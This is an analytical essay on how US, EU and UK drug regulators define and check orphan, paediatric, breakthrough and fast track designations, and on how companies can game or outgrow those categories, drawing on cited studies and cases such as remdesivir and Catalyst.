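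A year earlier, the committee had declined to accept lung cancers with a rearranged ALK gene as a subset. The case had seemed strong, since the rearrangement is a feature of the tumour and the company described its drug as a specific inhibitor of ALK. But the drug also blocked another protein, c-Met, so it might have worked in patients whose ALK gene was normal. The FDA, by contrast, gave orphan status to all three drugs it approved for ALK-positive lung cancer between 2011 and 2015.

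European regulators later wrote that there were "practically no recent examples" of companies successfully using a biological marker to define an orphan condition in the EU, according to *Regulators Detail Challenges in Defining Orphan Conditions in EU* (Mezher, 2018). The committee had also raised questions about larotrectinib as a treatment for lung cancers with a fusion of the NTRK genes. It instead granted the drug orphan status for salivary gland cancer, a recognised disease that needs no subset.

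The stricter rule makes slicing harder, but it can also exclude a drug that really has few patients. Researchers may also discover later that a drug helps more patients than they expected. Doctors once assumed that tamoxifen would help children with neurofibromatosis, a genetic disorder that causes tumours, only if the tumours had oestrogen receptors. Children whose tumours lacked the receptors later appeared to benefit too. Researchers similarly expected cetuximab to work only in colorectal cancers without a KRAS mutation, until some studies indicated that certain patients with the mutation also benefit. In both cases, an honest company could have proposed a subset that later proved too narrow.

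### How common is slicing?

*Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) provides the most direct evidence. It reviews every new therapeutic drug that the FDA approved with an orphan designation from 2009 to 2015 and identifies those approved for a subset of patients with a more common disease, where a genetic variant or other diagnostic test defines the subset. It then examines each drug's trials, price, sales and later uses.

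The FDA approved 229 new drugs in those years, and 84 of them (37%) had orphan status. Only 13 of the 84 were for subsets defined by a marker. If the FDA had denied orphan status to all 13, the orphan share of new drugs would still have been 31%. Such subsets were more common in cancer, where they accounted for 11 of the 39 orphan drugs.

Even 13 may be too many. Two of the drugs treat cystic fibrosis in patients with particular mutations, but cystic fibrosis as a whole is a rare disease, so neither drug needed a subset to get below 200,000 patients. AJMC's *Assessing the Impact of the Orphan Drug Act 40 Years Later* lists cystic fibrosis among the non-cancer diseases with the most orphan designations.

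However, the study would miss some slicing. It covered only subsets defined by a diagnostic marker, not groups defined by age or by failure to respond to other treatments. It also covered only each drug's first approval, but much of the growth in orphan approvals since 1983 has come from additional uses of drugs already on the market.

*A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, by FDA staff, found that the agency granted nearly seven times as many orphan designations in the decade to 2022 as in the programme's first decade. The designations covered 1,079 diseases, but 54 of these accounted for almost half of the total, and pancreatic cancer had 185 designations. Many designations are therefore for different drugs aimed at the same few diseases. The best-known diseases on the list, such as sickle cell disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, are not subsets of more common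 ones. This makes it less likely that splitting common diseases drives the growth, although a count by disease can't show how many of the other designations relied on a subset.

Companies can also fairly reply that many of the smaller groups reflect a better understanding of biology. Doctors used to classify cancers mainly by the organ where they began. FDA's *Tissue Agnostic Therapies in Oncology*, a discussion paper for a public workshop, describes how doctors began dividing breast cancers by hormone receptors decades ago and, more recently, lung cancers by changes in genes such as ALK and EGFR. These markers help doctors predict how a patient will fare and give drug developers targets. About 5% of non-small-cell lung cancers, which make up most lung cancers, have the ALK rearrangement. A drug that works only against those tumours would have the same small group of patients even if orphan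 status did not exist.

This convincingly answers the accusation of gaming, but it does not show that the companies needed a subsidy, a question that interests Kesselheim and colleagues more. The 13 drugs took a median of 4.6 years to get from the first human trials to an application, compared with 6.9 years for cancer drugs without orphan status in a similar period. Their main trials gave the drug to a median of only 225 people. The cancer drugs among them cost a median of $9,897 a month, compared with $8,701 for cancer drugs without orphan status. One of them, crizotinib, had US sales of $438 million in 2014.

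The comparison of development times is not quite fair, because all 13 drugs also had at least one other special status that might have sped up their development. The researchers also cite the drugs' later uses as a sign that the original groups were too narrow. About half the drugs gained another approved use, and medical guidelines supported further unapproved uses for all eight cancer drugs that had been on sale long enough to check. But some of those uses were also narrow, and did not turn a drug for a small group into one for a common disease. Guidelines supported ceritinib, for example, in a few other rare tumours with an ALK rearrangement.

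The prices and sales are harder to dismiss. Congress treated a small number of patients as a sign that a drug would be unprofitable, which worked better when few companies could charge $10,000 a month. Biologists have since identified more small groups of patients who can be profitable to treat. Most of the 13 drugs are therefore better described as cases of drift than of gaming, because the companies described their drugs accurately but the definition was no longer a good guide to which drugs need help.

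Kesselheim and colleagues suggest counting patients by the drug's target instead of by disease. A drug aimed at ALK would qualify only if fewer than 200,000 people had the relevant mutation across all cancers. In their example, if 180,000 people had the mutation in one disease and 60,000 had it in another, the total would be 240,000 and the drug would lose its orphan status. A company could no longer stay below the threshold by seeking a separate designation for each organ. The change would not affect a profitable drug whose target is rare across all diseases.

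The FDA has moved partway towards this idea. In 2017 it granted larotrectinib and entrectinib orphan designations for solid tumours with NTRK fusions, its first designations for tumours that share a molecular marker wherever they occur in the body. But it still recognises subsets within a single organ, and it has cautioned that the tissue where a tumour grows may affect how well a targeted drug works.

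### The children's share of a common disease

For years the FDA also made an exception to the subset rule for children. If a disease was common overall but fewer than 200,000 of its patients were under 17, a company could get orphan status for its drug in those patients alone, without having to show that the drug was unsuitable for adults. FDA's *Clarification of Orphan Designation of Drugs and Biologics for Pediatric Subpopulations* (2018) gives HIV and ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, as examples.

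The FDA had a good reason to start doing this. Companies had often left children out of their research on drugs for common diseases. No law yet specifically promoted studies in children, but the agency could already offer orphan incentives.

In 1997 Congress offered six more months of market exclusivity to companies that studied their drugs in children at the FDA's request. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 made such studies compulsory for many drugs. A company that applies for approval of a new active ingredient, or of a new use or dosage form of an old one, normally has to assess the drug in children of all relevant ages. The act exempted applications for any use with an orphan designation.

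The exemption gave companies a way to avoid the studies:

1. A company with a drug for ulcerative colitis obtained an orphan designation for children with the disease.
2. It applied for approval to sell the drug to adults, which would normally have obliged it to study the drug in children.
3. The designation exempted it from that duty, because the FDA interpreted the exemption as covering adults with the same disease.
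4. The designation rewarded children's studies but did not require any, so the company could sell the drug to adults without ever doing them.

A status the FDA created to encourage children's studies could therefore excuse a company from doing them. Some companies with these designations did complete the studies or planned to, but the FDA acknowledged that others might never do so. Children already wait an average of ten years or more after adults for a drug to be approved for them, according to a joint letter on the American Academy of Pediatrics website.

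Like the 2003 law, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 attached new benefits to orphan status. Companies commenting on the subset rule pointed out that the Act had exempted orphan drugs from an annual industry fee and excluded them from a compulsory discount programme. Each addition raises V, the value of the status, while the test for getting it stays the same. A definition that is safe enough when it brings a tax credit may attract more gaming once other laws attach benefits to it.

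Advocates tried and failed to use the 2017 FDA funding law to close the loophole, according to Pink Sheet's *Orphan Pediatric Loophole To Be Closed By US FDA*. Congress did narrow the exemption for certain targeted cancer drugs. *FDA to Close Loophole Allowing Companies to Skirt Pediatric Study Requirements* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced that September that the agency would close the rest of the loophole itself. It could do so without new legislation because the children's designation was its own practice.

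In December 2017 the FDA published draft guidance that called the problem an "unintended loophole" (FDA, 2017). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency stopped deciding pending requests until the guidance was final, which prevented companies from rushing to obtain designations before the change. The FDA published the final version on 26 July 2018 (Mezher, 2018, *FDA Finalizes Guidance Closing Pediatric Study Loophole*).

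Under the guidance, the FDA no longer expected to grant a designation just because few children have a common disease. A drug for children can still qualify if the whole disease is rare, if the children's form is a different disease that is itself rare, or if the children form a proper orphan subset because the drug would be unsuitable for adults. These are the ordinary rules, and the FDA closed the loophole mainly by ending an exception to them.

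BIO broadly supported the change but disliked the word "loophole", which it thought implied that companies had acted improperly. *Orphan Designation Loophole* (Brennan, 2018) reports that BIO pointed out that the FDA's own reading of the law had allowed the designations. Much of the fault did lie in the rules, because the FDA had invited companies to separate children from adults and had then interpreted the exemption broadly. A company that sought the designation with no intention of studying children was still gaming it, but an outsider could not distinguish that company from one that planned a trial and later dropped it.

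The FDA let companies keep their existing designations and the benefits that came with them. A research integrity programme at Yale University had asked the agency to publish a list of the drugs whose makers had used the loophole to skip studies in children, and to press those companies to do the studies voluntarily.

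## When eligibility is checked

The FDA followed its usual practice when it let companies keep the children's designations. American orphan status depends on the facts on the day a company requests it, and the agency rarely reconsiders it. The European Union checks eligibility twice, the second time just before the drug goes on sale. In the years between the two checks, a disease can spread or a rival can bring out a better treatment, so the date of the check can matter as much as the wording of the definition.

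### One check or two

A company seeking American orphan status must meet the 200,000-patient limit "at the time of the submission of the request", according to the rule quoted in KFF Health News' *Gilead Rescinds Orphan Drug Status Request For Potential Coronavirus Treatment*. *The Orphan Drug Act and Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc., v. Becerra* (Rogers, 2023), a report for Congress, lists three grounds on which the FDA may revoke the status: the request contained a false statement of material fact, it left out required information, or the drug did not qualify when the company applied. Later growth in the number of patients is not one of them. Breakthrough status is less secure, because the FDA can withdraw it if later evidence is disappointing.

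Revocations are rare and tend to correct mistakes in the original decision. In 2019 the FDA revoked the orphan designation of Sublocade, a treatment for opioid use disorder, because the designation was based on unreasonable assumptions about market size, according to Pink Sheet's *Gilead's Request To Revoke Remdesivir Orphan Designation Reflects Pandemic Pressures* (2020).

In Europe, a company must show that the disease is rare and that either no satisfactory treatment exists or its drug would bring a "significant benefit" over existing treatments. The European Medicines Agency's orphan committee accepts assumptions and preliminary data about that benefit at the first check, but only scientific data at the second, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The committee does the second check after the agency has assessed the drug, because that assessment determines which use the company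 may sell it for. Market exclusivity depends on passing this second check, as the agency's *Applying for marketing authorisation* explains.

A drug can lose its orphan status because of events outside its maker's control. Bristol-Myers Squibb had already applied to sell Empliciti, a cancer drug, when the EU authorised a rival called Kyprolis. The committee asked the company to show that Empliciti was better than Kyprolis, although little data on Kyprolis was available. The European Commission removed Empliciti from the orphan register, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in December 2018, according to an article on Mondaq.

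Approval data give only a loose upper limit on how often drugs lose their orphan status this way. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency*, by Martin and colleagues, followed 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted from 2011 to 2023. Europe authorised 29% with orphan status and 38% without it, and did not authorise the other 33%. More than half of the approvals that reached Europe had no orphan status there. The share that failed the second check is probably much smaller, because the 38% can include drugs that never had a European designation. Martin and colleagues attribute the discordance partly to Europe's stricter treatment of subsets defined by biological markers, which can stop a drug at the first check.

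A count of formal refusals would understate the number of failures, because companies can withdraw an application before it is refused. Of the unsuccessful subset applications that Tsigkos and colleagues describe, only one reached a final committee opinion.

Britain has a third arrangement, with no early orphan designation, so a company learns whether its drug has orphan status only through its application to sell the drug, according to Sidley's *The Evolving Global Landscape for Orphan Drug Exclusivity* (2026).

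| When officials check | Where | Position of an honest company during development | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company requests the status | United States | It knows that it has the status | A disease that becomes common, or a better rival treatment |
| At the request and again at approval | European Union | It has early help but may lose the exclusivity | Common use after the drug goes on sale |
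| At approval only | United Kingdom | It has no formal decision to rely on | Common use after the drug goes on sale |

### Remdesivir

In early March 2020, Gilead requested orphan status for remdesivir, an experimental antiviral, as a treatment for Covid-19. The FDA granted it on 23 March, when the US had 44,183 recorded cases (Sandburg, 2020, *Orphan Drug Designation For Remdesivir Is 'Consistent' With Precedent*). Several groups called on the FDA to revoke the designation, arguing that the count would soon pass 200,000. It had passed 50,000 by 25 March, when Gilead asked the FDA to rescind the status. The agency did so by that evening.

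Gilead's claim was correct under the rule, which counts only the people who have the disease on the day of the request. Why Gilead wanted orphan status is less clear. Gilead (2020) pointed out that the status would have spared it from submitting a plan for studies in children, and that reviewing such a plan can take up to 210 days. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA usually wants the plan before phase 3 trials begin, a stage remdesivir had already passed. It wrote that the agency would probably have granted at least a partial waiver anyway. A former FDA lawyer suggested that the company may have wanted the tax credit rather than the exclusivity.

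Whatever the motive, the status could have brought seven years of exclusivity for treating a disease that was about to become very common. The FDA had no obvious ground for revoking it because the request had been accurate. The outcome therefore depended on public pressure and Gilead's response, which is a poor safeguard because few companies voluntarily give up the status once the exclusivity has begun. By March 2020, companies had withdrawn the designations of 744 unapproved drugs but only four approved ones.

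The European Medicines Agency told Pink Sheet that it expected infections to pass its own threshold soon. A rule based on forecasts would have stopped the claim earlier, but it would require officials to predict the course of every growing disease. Counting patients again at approval is simpler. Under that rule, Gilead could have had help with its trials in March and still lost the exclusivity if the disease was common by the time the drug was ready.

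### A rare use first, a common use later

Counting patients when a drug is first approved leaves out those who take it for a more common disease later. The FDA first approved rituximab for a rare form of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, and later for rheumatoid arthritis, which affects 1.3 million Americans. *Johns Hopkins Researchers Call for Orphan Drug Reform* (Mezher, 2015) reports on a commentary that presents this sequence of approvals as gaming the Orphan Drug Act.

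Rituximab is a weak example of gaming because a company that wants approval for arthritis has to test the drug in people with arthritis, and the orphan tax credit for lymphoma trials does not cover that. Lanthier's figures also suggest that companies rarely take this route from a rare disease to a common one.

The same commentary has two more troubling examples. Lidoderm, a patch for nerve pain after shingles, earned 82.3% of its revenue from off-label use, meaning prescriptions for conditions the FDA had not approved it to treat. The share was 87.8% for modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy.

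Off-label sales can benefit from orphan exclusivity even though no official has granted exclusivity for those uses. A generic drug's label must include at least one approved use. If the original drug is approved only for a rare disease and that use is still under exclusivity, the FDA cannot approve the generic, and the original company keeps the off-label market too. This can happen without the company planning it, because doctors decide what to prescribe.

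Only a check on sales would catch such a drug. The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest shortening exclusivity once profits reach a benchmark. They also point to Japan, which taxes a company whose orphan drug earns more than 100 million yen a year until the company has repaid its subsidies. A company whose drug stays below that threshold keeps its whole subsidy, so the rule does little to discourage work on diseases that really are unprofitable to treat.

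### Catalyst and the size of the reward

A legislature can also leave a status in place and limit the benefits that come with it. The FDA usually designates a drug for an entire rare disease, to encourage the company to study the drug in everyone who has the disease. But approval covers only the patients for whom the company has adequate data, and the FDA has long limited the seven years of exclusivity to that approved use.

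Catalyst Pharmaceuticals challenged this practice in court. It sold Firdapse for adults with Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, a rare disorder that weakens the muscles. During Firdapse's exclusivity, the FDA approved Ruzurgi, a rival with the same active ingredient, for patients aged 6 to 17. Catalyst lost in the trial court, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that, under the statute's wording, exclusivity covered the "same disease or condition" and not just the approved use.

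The FDA gave the example of a drug designated for cystic fibrosis but approved only for adults with one particular mutation. Under the ruling, its maker could block other companies from marketing the same drug for children or for patients without the mutation. Children were likely to lose most, because companies often study drugs in children later than in adults.

The FDA set aside Ruzurgi's approval, as the court required, but announced in January 2023 that it would keep applying its own rule to other drugs. That led to the Valtoco and Libervant case, which the agency lost in February 2025. A year later Congress changed the law so that the exclusivity covers the "same approved use or indication", according to Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026). Companies no longer have the broader right that the courts had found. The change also applies to drugs that already had a designation or approval.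 Koblitz (2026), in *FDA’s Getting its Fix*, expects that the FDA will have to review its list of active exclusivities to work out what each one now blocks.

This arrangement tells a company its status early and ties exclusivity to what the company has proved by the time of approval. It removes the advantage of testing a drug in a few easy patients and claiming exclusivity for the rest. It doesn't address diseases like Covid-19, where the number of patients grows quickly, because nobody counts the patients again.

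### Medicare and the second use

A benefit that Congress added later can change which uses a company wants to add to a drug's label. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends most on. The act excluded a drug from negotiation if it had a designation for only one rare disease and all its approved uses were for that disease. A designation for a second rare disease ended the exclusion, so a company with a profitable drug for one rare disease could lose money by developing it for another.

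Congress widened the exclusion in the tax and spending law of July 2025. For negotiated prices that take effect from 2028, a drug can now have designations for any number of rare diseases and stay excluded, as long as all its approved uses are for rare diseases. Approval for a common disease still ends the exclusion, but the waiting period before negotiation now starts only when the drug loses its excluded status.

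Medicare officials apply this test each time they select drugs, so a drug can lose its exclusion years after approval. A drug like rituximab would lose it on gaining approval for arthritis. But a drug that earned seven-eighths of its revenue from off-label use could keep it, because the test is based on approved uses rather than sales. Repeating the test does not fix this flaw, which gives companies a reason to leave a common use off the label.

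### Stacking rare uses in Europe

European law has so far given each new rare use of a drug its own ten years of exclusivity. Bostyn (2021), in *Tackling Salami Slicing and Indication Stacking in Orphan Drug Innovation Incentives*, calls the result "indication stacking" and counts 22 orphan drugs with stacked uses. The European Commission thought the harm was limited, because each period protects only one use and a generic company can sell the drug for the others. Bostyn is more worried, because doctors may prescribe the generic for a use still under exclusivity, and courts have already held generic companies liable for patent infringement in similar situations. Generic companies may therefore wait until the last period ends before selling the drug.

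The EU has adopted a reform that ends separate market exclusivity periods. The regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). *EU Pharma Package* (D'Joos, 2026) explains that under the compromise text, all of a company's orphan authorisations for one active substance share a single period, which starts with the first authorisation. Sidley gives the basic length as nine years, or eleven for a "breakthrough" orphan drug, with one extra year for each of up to two additional rare conditions, for a maximum of thirteen years.

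Suppose a company has a drug that is not a breakthrough and wins approval to sell it for one rare disease at the start, a second in year 4 and a third in year 7.

| Approved use | Exclusivity ends under the old rules | Exclusivity ends under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| First disease (year 0) | Year 10 | Year 11 |
| Second disease (year 4) | Year 14 | Year 11 |
| Third disease (year 7) | Year 17 | Year 11 |

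The third use would get four years of exclusivity instead of ten. Under the reform, a designation will also lapse after seven years unless the company shows that promising studies are under way.

The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the compromise text as applying the single period to additional rare uses as soon as the regulation enters into force, although others dispute this. The firm suggested that companies close to applying for a second orphan authorisation might speed up their applications. The FDA prevented a similar rush by pausing children's designations.

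### Whether later checks deter investment

EUCOPE, a European pharmaceutical trade group, warned that sharply limiting exclusivity for new rare uses could hamper investment, according to Pink Sheet's *EU Regulatory Reforms Mean Many Orphan Drug Producers Won’t Benefit From Incentives*. Checking eligibility a second time, at approval, can also hamper investment. In an invented example, a drug costs $40 million to develop, has a 50% chance of approval, and would earn $100 million with exclusivity and nothing without it. The company expects to earn $50 million, more than the development cost, so it goes ahead. If there is also a 30% chance that the drug will lose its status at approval, the company expects only 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 million = $35 million, which is less than the development cost, so it drops the project.

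The objection is strongest when the check depends on events a company cannot predict. Bristol-Myers Squibb could not have planned its trials around a rival that was not yet on the market. A company can usually predict more accurately how many people will have a disease in five years, so a second patient count should deter fewer honest firms than a second comparison with rival drugs. The comparison is still useful because patients gain less from a drug when a better one already exists.

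Martin and colleagues doubt that orphan incentives are the main reason companies launch drugs in Europe. They suggest that many American orphan drugs never arrive because the European market is not commercially attractive enough. But their study found associations and cannot establish causes. It also covers drugs that companies had already developed for the US, so it provides little evidence about projects that investors never funded.

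The drawbacks of a late check also depend on which benefit is at stake. Tax credits and scientific advice are useful during development, and a company that might have to repay the credits would find it harder to plan. Exclusivity has no value until the drug is approved. If Congress required a second patient count only for exclusivity, a company in Gilead's position could still get help with its trials, but it would not get seven years of exclusivity for treating a common disease.

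## Categories that an official must judge

Officials can count patients when they assess orphan status, but they have no similar number to check for fast track or breakthrough status. They have to judge how promising a drug is, usually years before anyone knows whether it works. Without a numerical threshold, a company cannot design a drug to just meet it, but it can apply with thin evidence and hope for a generous official.

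### How much evidence each test demands

Fast track requires only the potential to meet an unmet medical need, while breakthrough status requires "preliminary clinical evidence" that the drug may be a substantial improvement. The FDA has 60 days to decide on a breakthrough request, according to *Decisions on Non-oncology Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests in 2017–2019* (Poddar, Raggio and Concato, 2023), a study by FDA staff.

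The fast track figures below come from FDA's *CDER Fast Track Designation Requests Received*, which covers the agency's drug centre but not its smaller centre for biological products. The breakthrough totals come from *Breakthrough Therapies*, a database run by the patient-advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. The database has no total for denials, so the table uses an earlier count that Poddar and colleagues cite.

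| | Fast track | Breakthrough therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Least evidence that can be enough | Laboratory or animal data | Early results from patients |
| Requests | 3,704 (fiscal years 1998 to 2024) | 1,622 (2012 to June 2026) |
| Granted | 2,438 (66%) | 634 (39%) |
| Denied | 1,042 (28%) | 182 of the 364 requests that the drug centre received by June 2016 (50%) |

Campaigners for the breakthrough programme expected two or three designations a year, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Too Many Breakthroughs?* (2015). Scientific American's *Pharmaceutical Industry Scrambles to Fast-Track Drugs* reported that by October 2013 companies had submitted 99 requests and the FDA had denied 47. From September 2012 to December 2014, the FDA's drug centre granted 32% of requests and denied 53%, and companies withdrew 15%, according to Pink Sheet's *‘Breakthrough’ Request Success Tied To Data Reliability*.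 Some of those companies withdrew because officials had told them to expect a denial, so the true failure rate was higher than 53%.

Companies have not become much more selective since then. Poddar and colleagues found that the FDA denied 61% of the non-cancer requests it decided from 2017 to 2019 (147 of 240). In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's centre for biological products received 27 requests, granted 10 and denied 13, according to its *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests Received by Fiscal Year*.

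Fast track requests have grown too, from 83 in 2012 to 312 in 2024. The FDA granted 79% of requests in 2013 but 64% in 2024, which could mean that companies now apply with weaker drugs or that officials have become stricter.

Drugs with breakthrough status are more likely to reach the market than drugs with fast track status. Pink Sheet's *Half Of US FDA’s Breakthrough Therapy Designations Have Resulted In Approval* counted 206 approvals among 397 breakthrough programmes (52%), compared with 258 among 1,388 fast track programmes (19%). It attributes the gap to the higher standard for breakthrough status. That is probably part of the reason, but companies also tend to get fast track status earlier, when a drug still has more trials in which it could fail. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if officials were equally good at identifying successful drugs for both statuses.

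### Why requests failed

In *Breakthrough Designation*, Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, presented the agency's review of the programme's first two years. The review compared 50 requests that the centre had granted with 86 it had denied.

| | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of patients in the trials | 88 | 51 |
| Average number of trials | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Requests with a randomised trial | 56% | 56% |
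| Requests with a blinded trial | 32% | 46% |
| Drugs for patients with a particular genetic feature | 38% | 20% |
| Diseases that already had an approved treatment | 64% | 49% |

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug. In a blinded trial, patients or researchers don't know who got it. Randomisation and blinding make a result more trustworthy, but neither was more common among the granted requests. The size of the drug's effect seemed to matter most. In successful requests, the drug generally cut the risk of a bad outcome, such as a cancer getting worse, by more than half. An improvement of about 10% was generally not enough.

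Pink Sheet reports a similar pattern for requests with data from randomised trials. Drugs whose requests were granted reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 52% on average (a hazard ratio of 0.48), compared with 32% for those whose requests were denied (0.68). Nearly all of these cases involved cancers or blood diseases, so the figures are of little help in judging what would count as a breakthrough for a condition such as depression.

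Most denials had several causes. Of the 86 in Woodcock's review, 57 cited a lack of efficacy and 80 cited some problem with the data or the trial. The trials in 31 requests had too few patients, and those in 25 used an unsuitable measure of benefit. Thirteen denials cited a post hoc analysis, in which researchers choose a comparison after seeing the results. A company that looks at enough groups of patients will usually find one in which its drug appears to work, so these 13 requests come closest to gaming, though the official noticed the problem in each one.

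A later FDA analysis counted missing data separately from poor trials. Brookings' *Event recap*, an account of a 2015 meeting on the programme, reports that about 72% of 109 denials related at least partly to trial design or analysis, and that about 53% related to the drug's failure to show a substantial improvement. A denial therefore often meant that the evidence was too weak to judge the drug, rather than that the drug offered no substantial improvement.

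Ariad, the maker of the lung cancer drug brigatinib, first asked for breakthrough status with data from 16 patients, according to BioWorld. The FDA said that the company was on the right track but had tested too few patients for too short a time. Ariad came back with about three times as much patient experience and got the status. From 2017 to 2019, eight of the 93 non-cancer requests that the FDA granted were for drugs it had earlier turned down.

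Judgment also let officials recognise drugs that a simple numerical test might have excluded. Merck's melanoma drug lambrolizumab, later sold as Keytruda, worked in only about 38% of patients, fewer than some other cancer drugs in development, but the FDA gave it breakthrough status. Scientific American reported that doctors valued its tolerable side effects and unusually long-lasting responses. A rule based on the percentage of patients who respond would have excluded the drug unless the threshold was below 38%, which might have admitted many lesser drugs.

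### Whether officials judge alike

The main protection against inconsistent decisions is a second review. The FDA division that specialises in the disease recommends whether to grant a request, and a council of senior officials then checks the recommendation. In the first two years the council agreed with the divisions 93% of the time. It rejected six requests that divisions wanted to grant and recommended granting two that they wanted to deny. The high rate of agreement is reassuring, though it may partly reflect the council deferring to specialists who knew the disease better.

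Success rates varied widely between fields. In the 2017 to 2019 study, the FDA granted 15 of 16 requests for blood diseases but only six of 29 in neurology. The FDA's neurologists may have been stricter, or haematology may have had better drugs. Outcomes also differ so much between diseases that Poddar and colleagues could not directly compare the strength of the evidence. An outsider therefore has no good way to tell inconsistent judgment from real differences between drugs.

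The effect of existing treatments was also hard to interpret. In the first two years, the granted requests were more likely than the denied ones to involve a disease with an approved treatment. FDA staff called this surprising, and one would expect the opposite, since a drug should qualify more easily when patients have no alternative. The later study found the expected pattern, with 47% of requests succeeding when no approved treatment existed and 28% when one did. The early review included cancer and the later one didn't, which may account for some of the difference.

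Company size also mattered. Companies with more than 15,000 employees won about 61% of their requests up to the end of 2014, while those with fewer than 250 won 19%. Large companies can afford bigger trials, so they may have had better evidence. But 83% of medium and large companies had already brought a drug through the FDA, compared with 15% of small and private ones. Some of their success may have come from knowing what officials wanted to see rather than from the drug itself.

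### What breakthrough status changed

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, tried to measure what the status itself achieved. They could not just compare breakthrough drugs with other drugs, because officials had already picked out the more promising ones. They instead worked in three steps:

1. They matched 60 breakthrough drugs with similar drugs from before the programme began in 2012, which would probably have qualified.
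2. They matched recent drugs without the status with similar earlier drugs.
3. They measured how development times had changed in each group and compared the two changes.

In an invented example, if development time rose by 200 days for ordinary drugs but fell by 150 days for breakthrough drugs, the estimated effect would be a saving of 350 days. The third step removes trends that affected every drug, provided they affected both groups equally.

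They found that breakthrough status shortened late-stage development by 23%. In one version of the calculation, the time from the start of phase 3 trials to the marketing application fell by 356 days. Fast track status had no such effect. Since the two statuses offer many of the same benefits, this suggests that the reduction came from the intensive advice that only breakthrough drugs receive. Less experienced companies gained the most in the phase 3 stage, as one would expect if the advice caused the reduction.

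The researchers found no detectable change in reports of harmful side effects per patient, and could rule out an increase of more than 20%. But they looked only at the first two to six months after approval, which is too soon to see harms that develop slowly. They also studied only drugs the FDA had approved, so the results don't show whether the extra attention helped or wasted time on drugs that failed.

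Breakthrough drugs were also 16 percentage points less likely to have had a randomised phase 3 trial and 45 points less likely to have had a double-blind one. Chandra and colleagues argue that simpler trials can be more efficient, and that patients with a fatal disease may be unwilling to risk getting a placebo. That is a fair defence when a drug has a dramatic effect, but if its early results were partly luck, a weaker trial is less likely to reveal it. The study did not test whether the drugs worked as well as promised.

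Breakthrough status makes little difference to how long the FDA takes to review an application. Ronnebaum's *Breakthrough Therapy (BT) and Fast Track (FT) Designations in New Drug Applications* covers 579 applications from 2013 to 2025, of which 28% had breakthrough status, 37% had fast track and 12% had both. For drugs approved on the first attempt, review took an average of 7.4 months with breakthrough status, 8.1 months with fast track, and 8.1 months with priority review but neither designation. Applications without priority review took 14.7 months. Breakthrough drugs were nearly twice as likely as others to get priority review, but the same strong evidence could have earned them both breakthrough status and priority review.

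### Taking the status back

The breakthrough law doesn't say whether the FDA can take the status away, as FDA Law Blog's *Through with Breakthrough?* (2022) points out. The agency has always maintained that it can, because it may give the status only to drugs that meet the legal criteria and has limited staff to advise their makers. FDA's *Considerations for Rescinding Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2022), a draft guidance document, gives three main reasons for doing so:

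- The FDA has approved another drug for the same need, and the breakthrough drug no longer looks like a substantial improvement.
- New data no longer support the original decision.
- The company has stopped developing the drug for that use.

The FDA first tells the company that it intends to rescind the status, and the company can send more data or ask for a meeting. In the drug centre, the division must also discuss the decision with the senior council.

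By the end of fiscal year 2021, FDA's drug centre had granted breakthrough status 417 times and rescinded it 35 times, or about 8%. Rescissions had reached 45 by September 2024, with a peak of 11 in 2020, according to FDA's *CDER Breakthrough Therapy Designations Withdrawn after Granting or Rescinded by Fiscal Year*. Companies voluntarily gave up the status in another 13 cases. FDA's centre for biological products had never rescinded the status.

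These numbers are small for a status that officials grant on early data, but the FDA does sometimes rescind it. Tonix Pharmaceuticals received breakthrough status in 2016 for a drug to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. In July 2018 it stopped a large trial because the drug did not outperform a placebo by enough. *FDA Rescinds Two Breakthrough Therapy Designations* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the FDA rescinded the status in March 2019.

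Rescinding breakthrough status is easier to justify than rescinding orphan status. The company keeps the advice it has already had and loses only future meetings and attention, not seven years of exclusivity on which it had based its investment. Under the draft guidance, however, the FDA may discount a disappointing later trial if the trial had serious flaws, so a company can try to keep its breakthrough status by criticising its own study.

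### Approval before the proof

Breakthrough status does not change the standard for approval, so the FDA can correct a designation it gave too generously when it reviews the drug. Accelerated approval offers less protection because the company can sell the drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, and confirm the real benefit in a later trial.

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug earns $10 million a month and has a 50% chance of failing that trial, after which the FDA would withdraw it. Each month of delay would be worth an average of $5 million to the company. Patients also become harder to recruit, because they can get the drug from a doctor without joining a trial in which they might receive something else.

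In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This addresses the recruitment problem better than a deadline would, because the company has to find at least some of its patients before the drug goes on sale. The company still has an incentive to run the trial slowly.

In its breakthrough decisions, the FDA generally doesn't count a drug with accelerated approval as an existing treatment until a later trial has confirmed its benefit. Until then, a rival can still claim to meet an unmet need, and the first company gains no advantage over that rival from an unconfirmed benefit.

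### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

The FDA announced this pilot programme in June 2025 with the aim of reviewing selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. According to McGovern, a product had to match at least one of five national priorities:

- responding to a public health crisis
- providing an innovative breakthrough therapy
- meeting a large unmet medical need
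- moving production to the US or making supply chains more resilient
- making treatment more affordable

Some of these criteria resemble the tests for fast track and breakthrough status, but without a stated minimum of evidence. The last two don't depend on how well the drug works, so a company could qualify with an ordinary drug if officials liked the drug's price or the factory's location.

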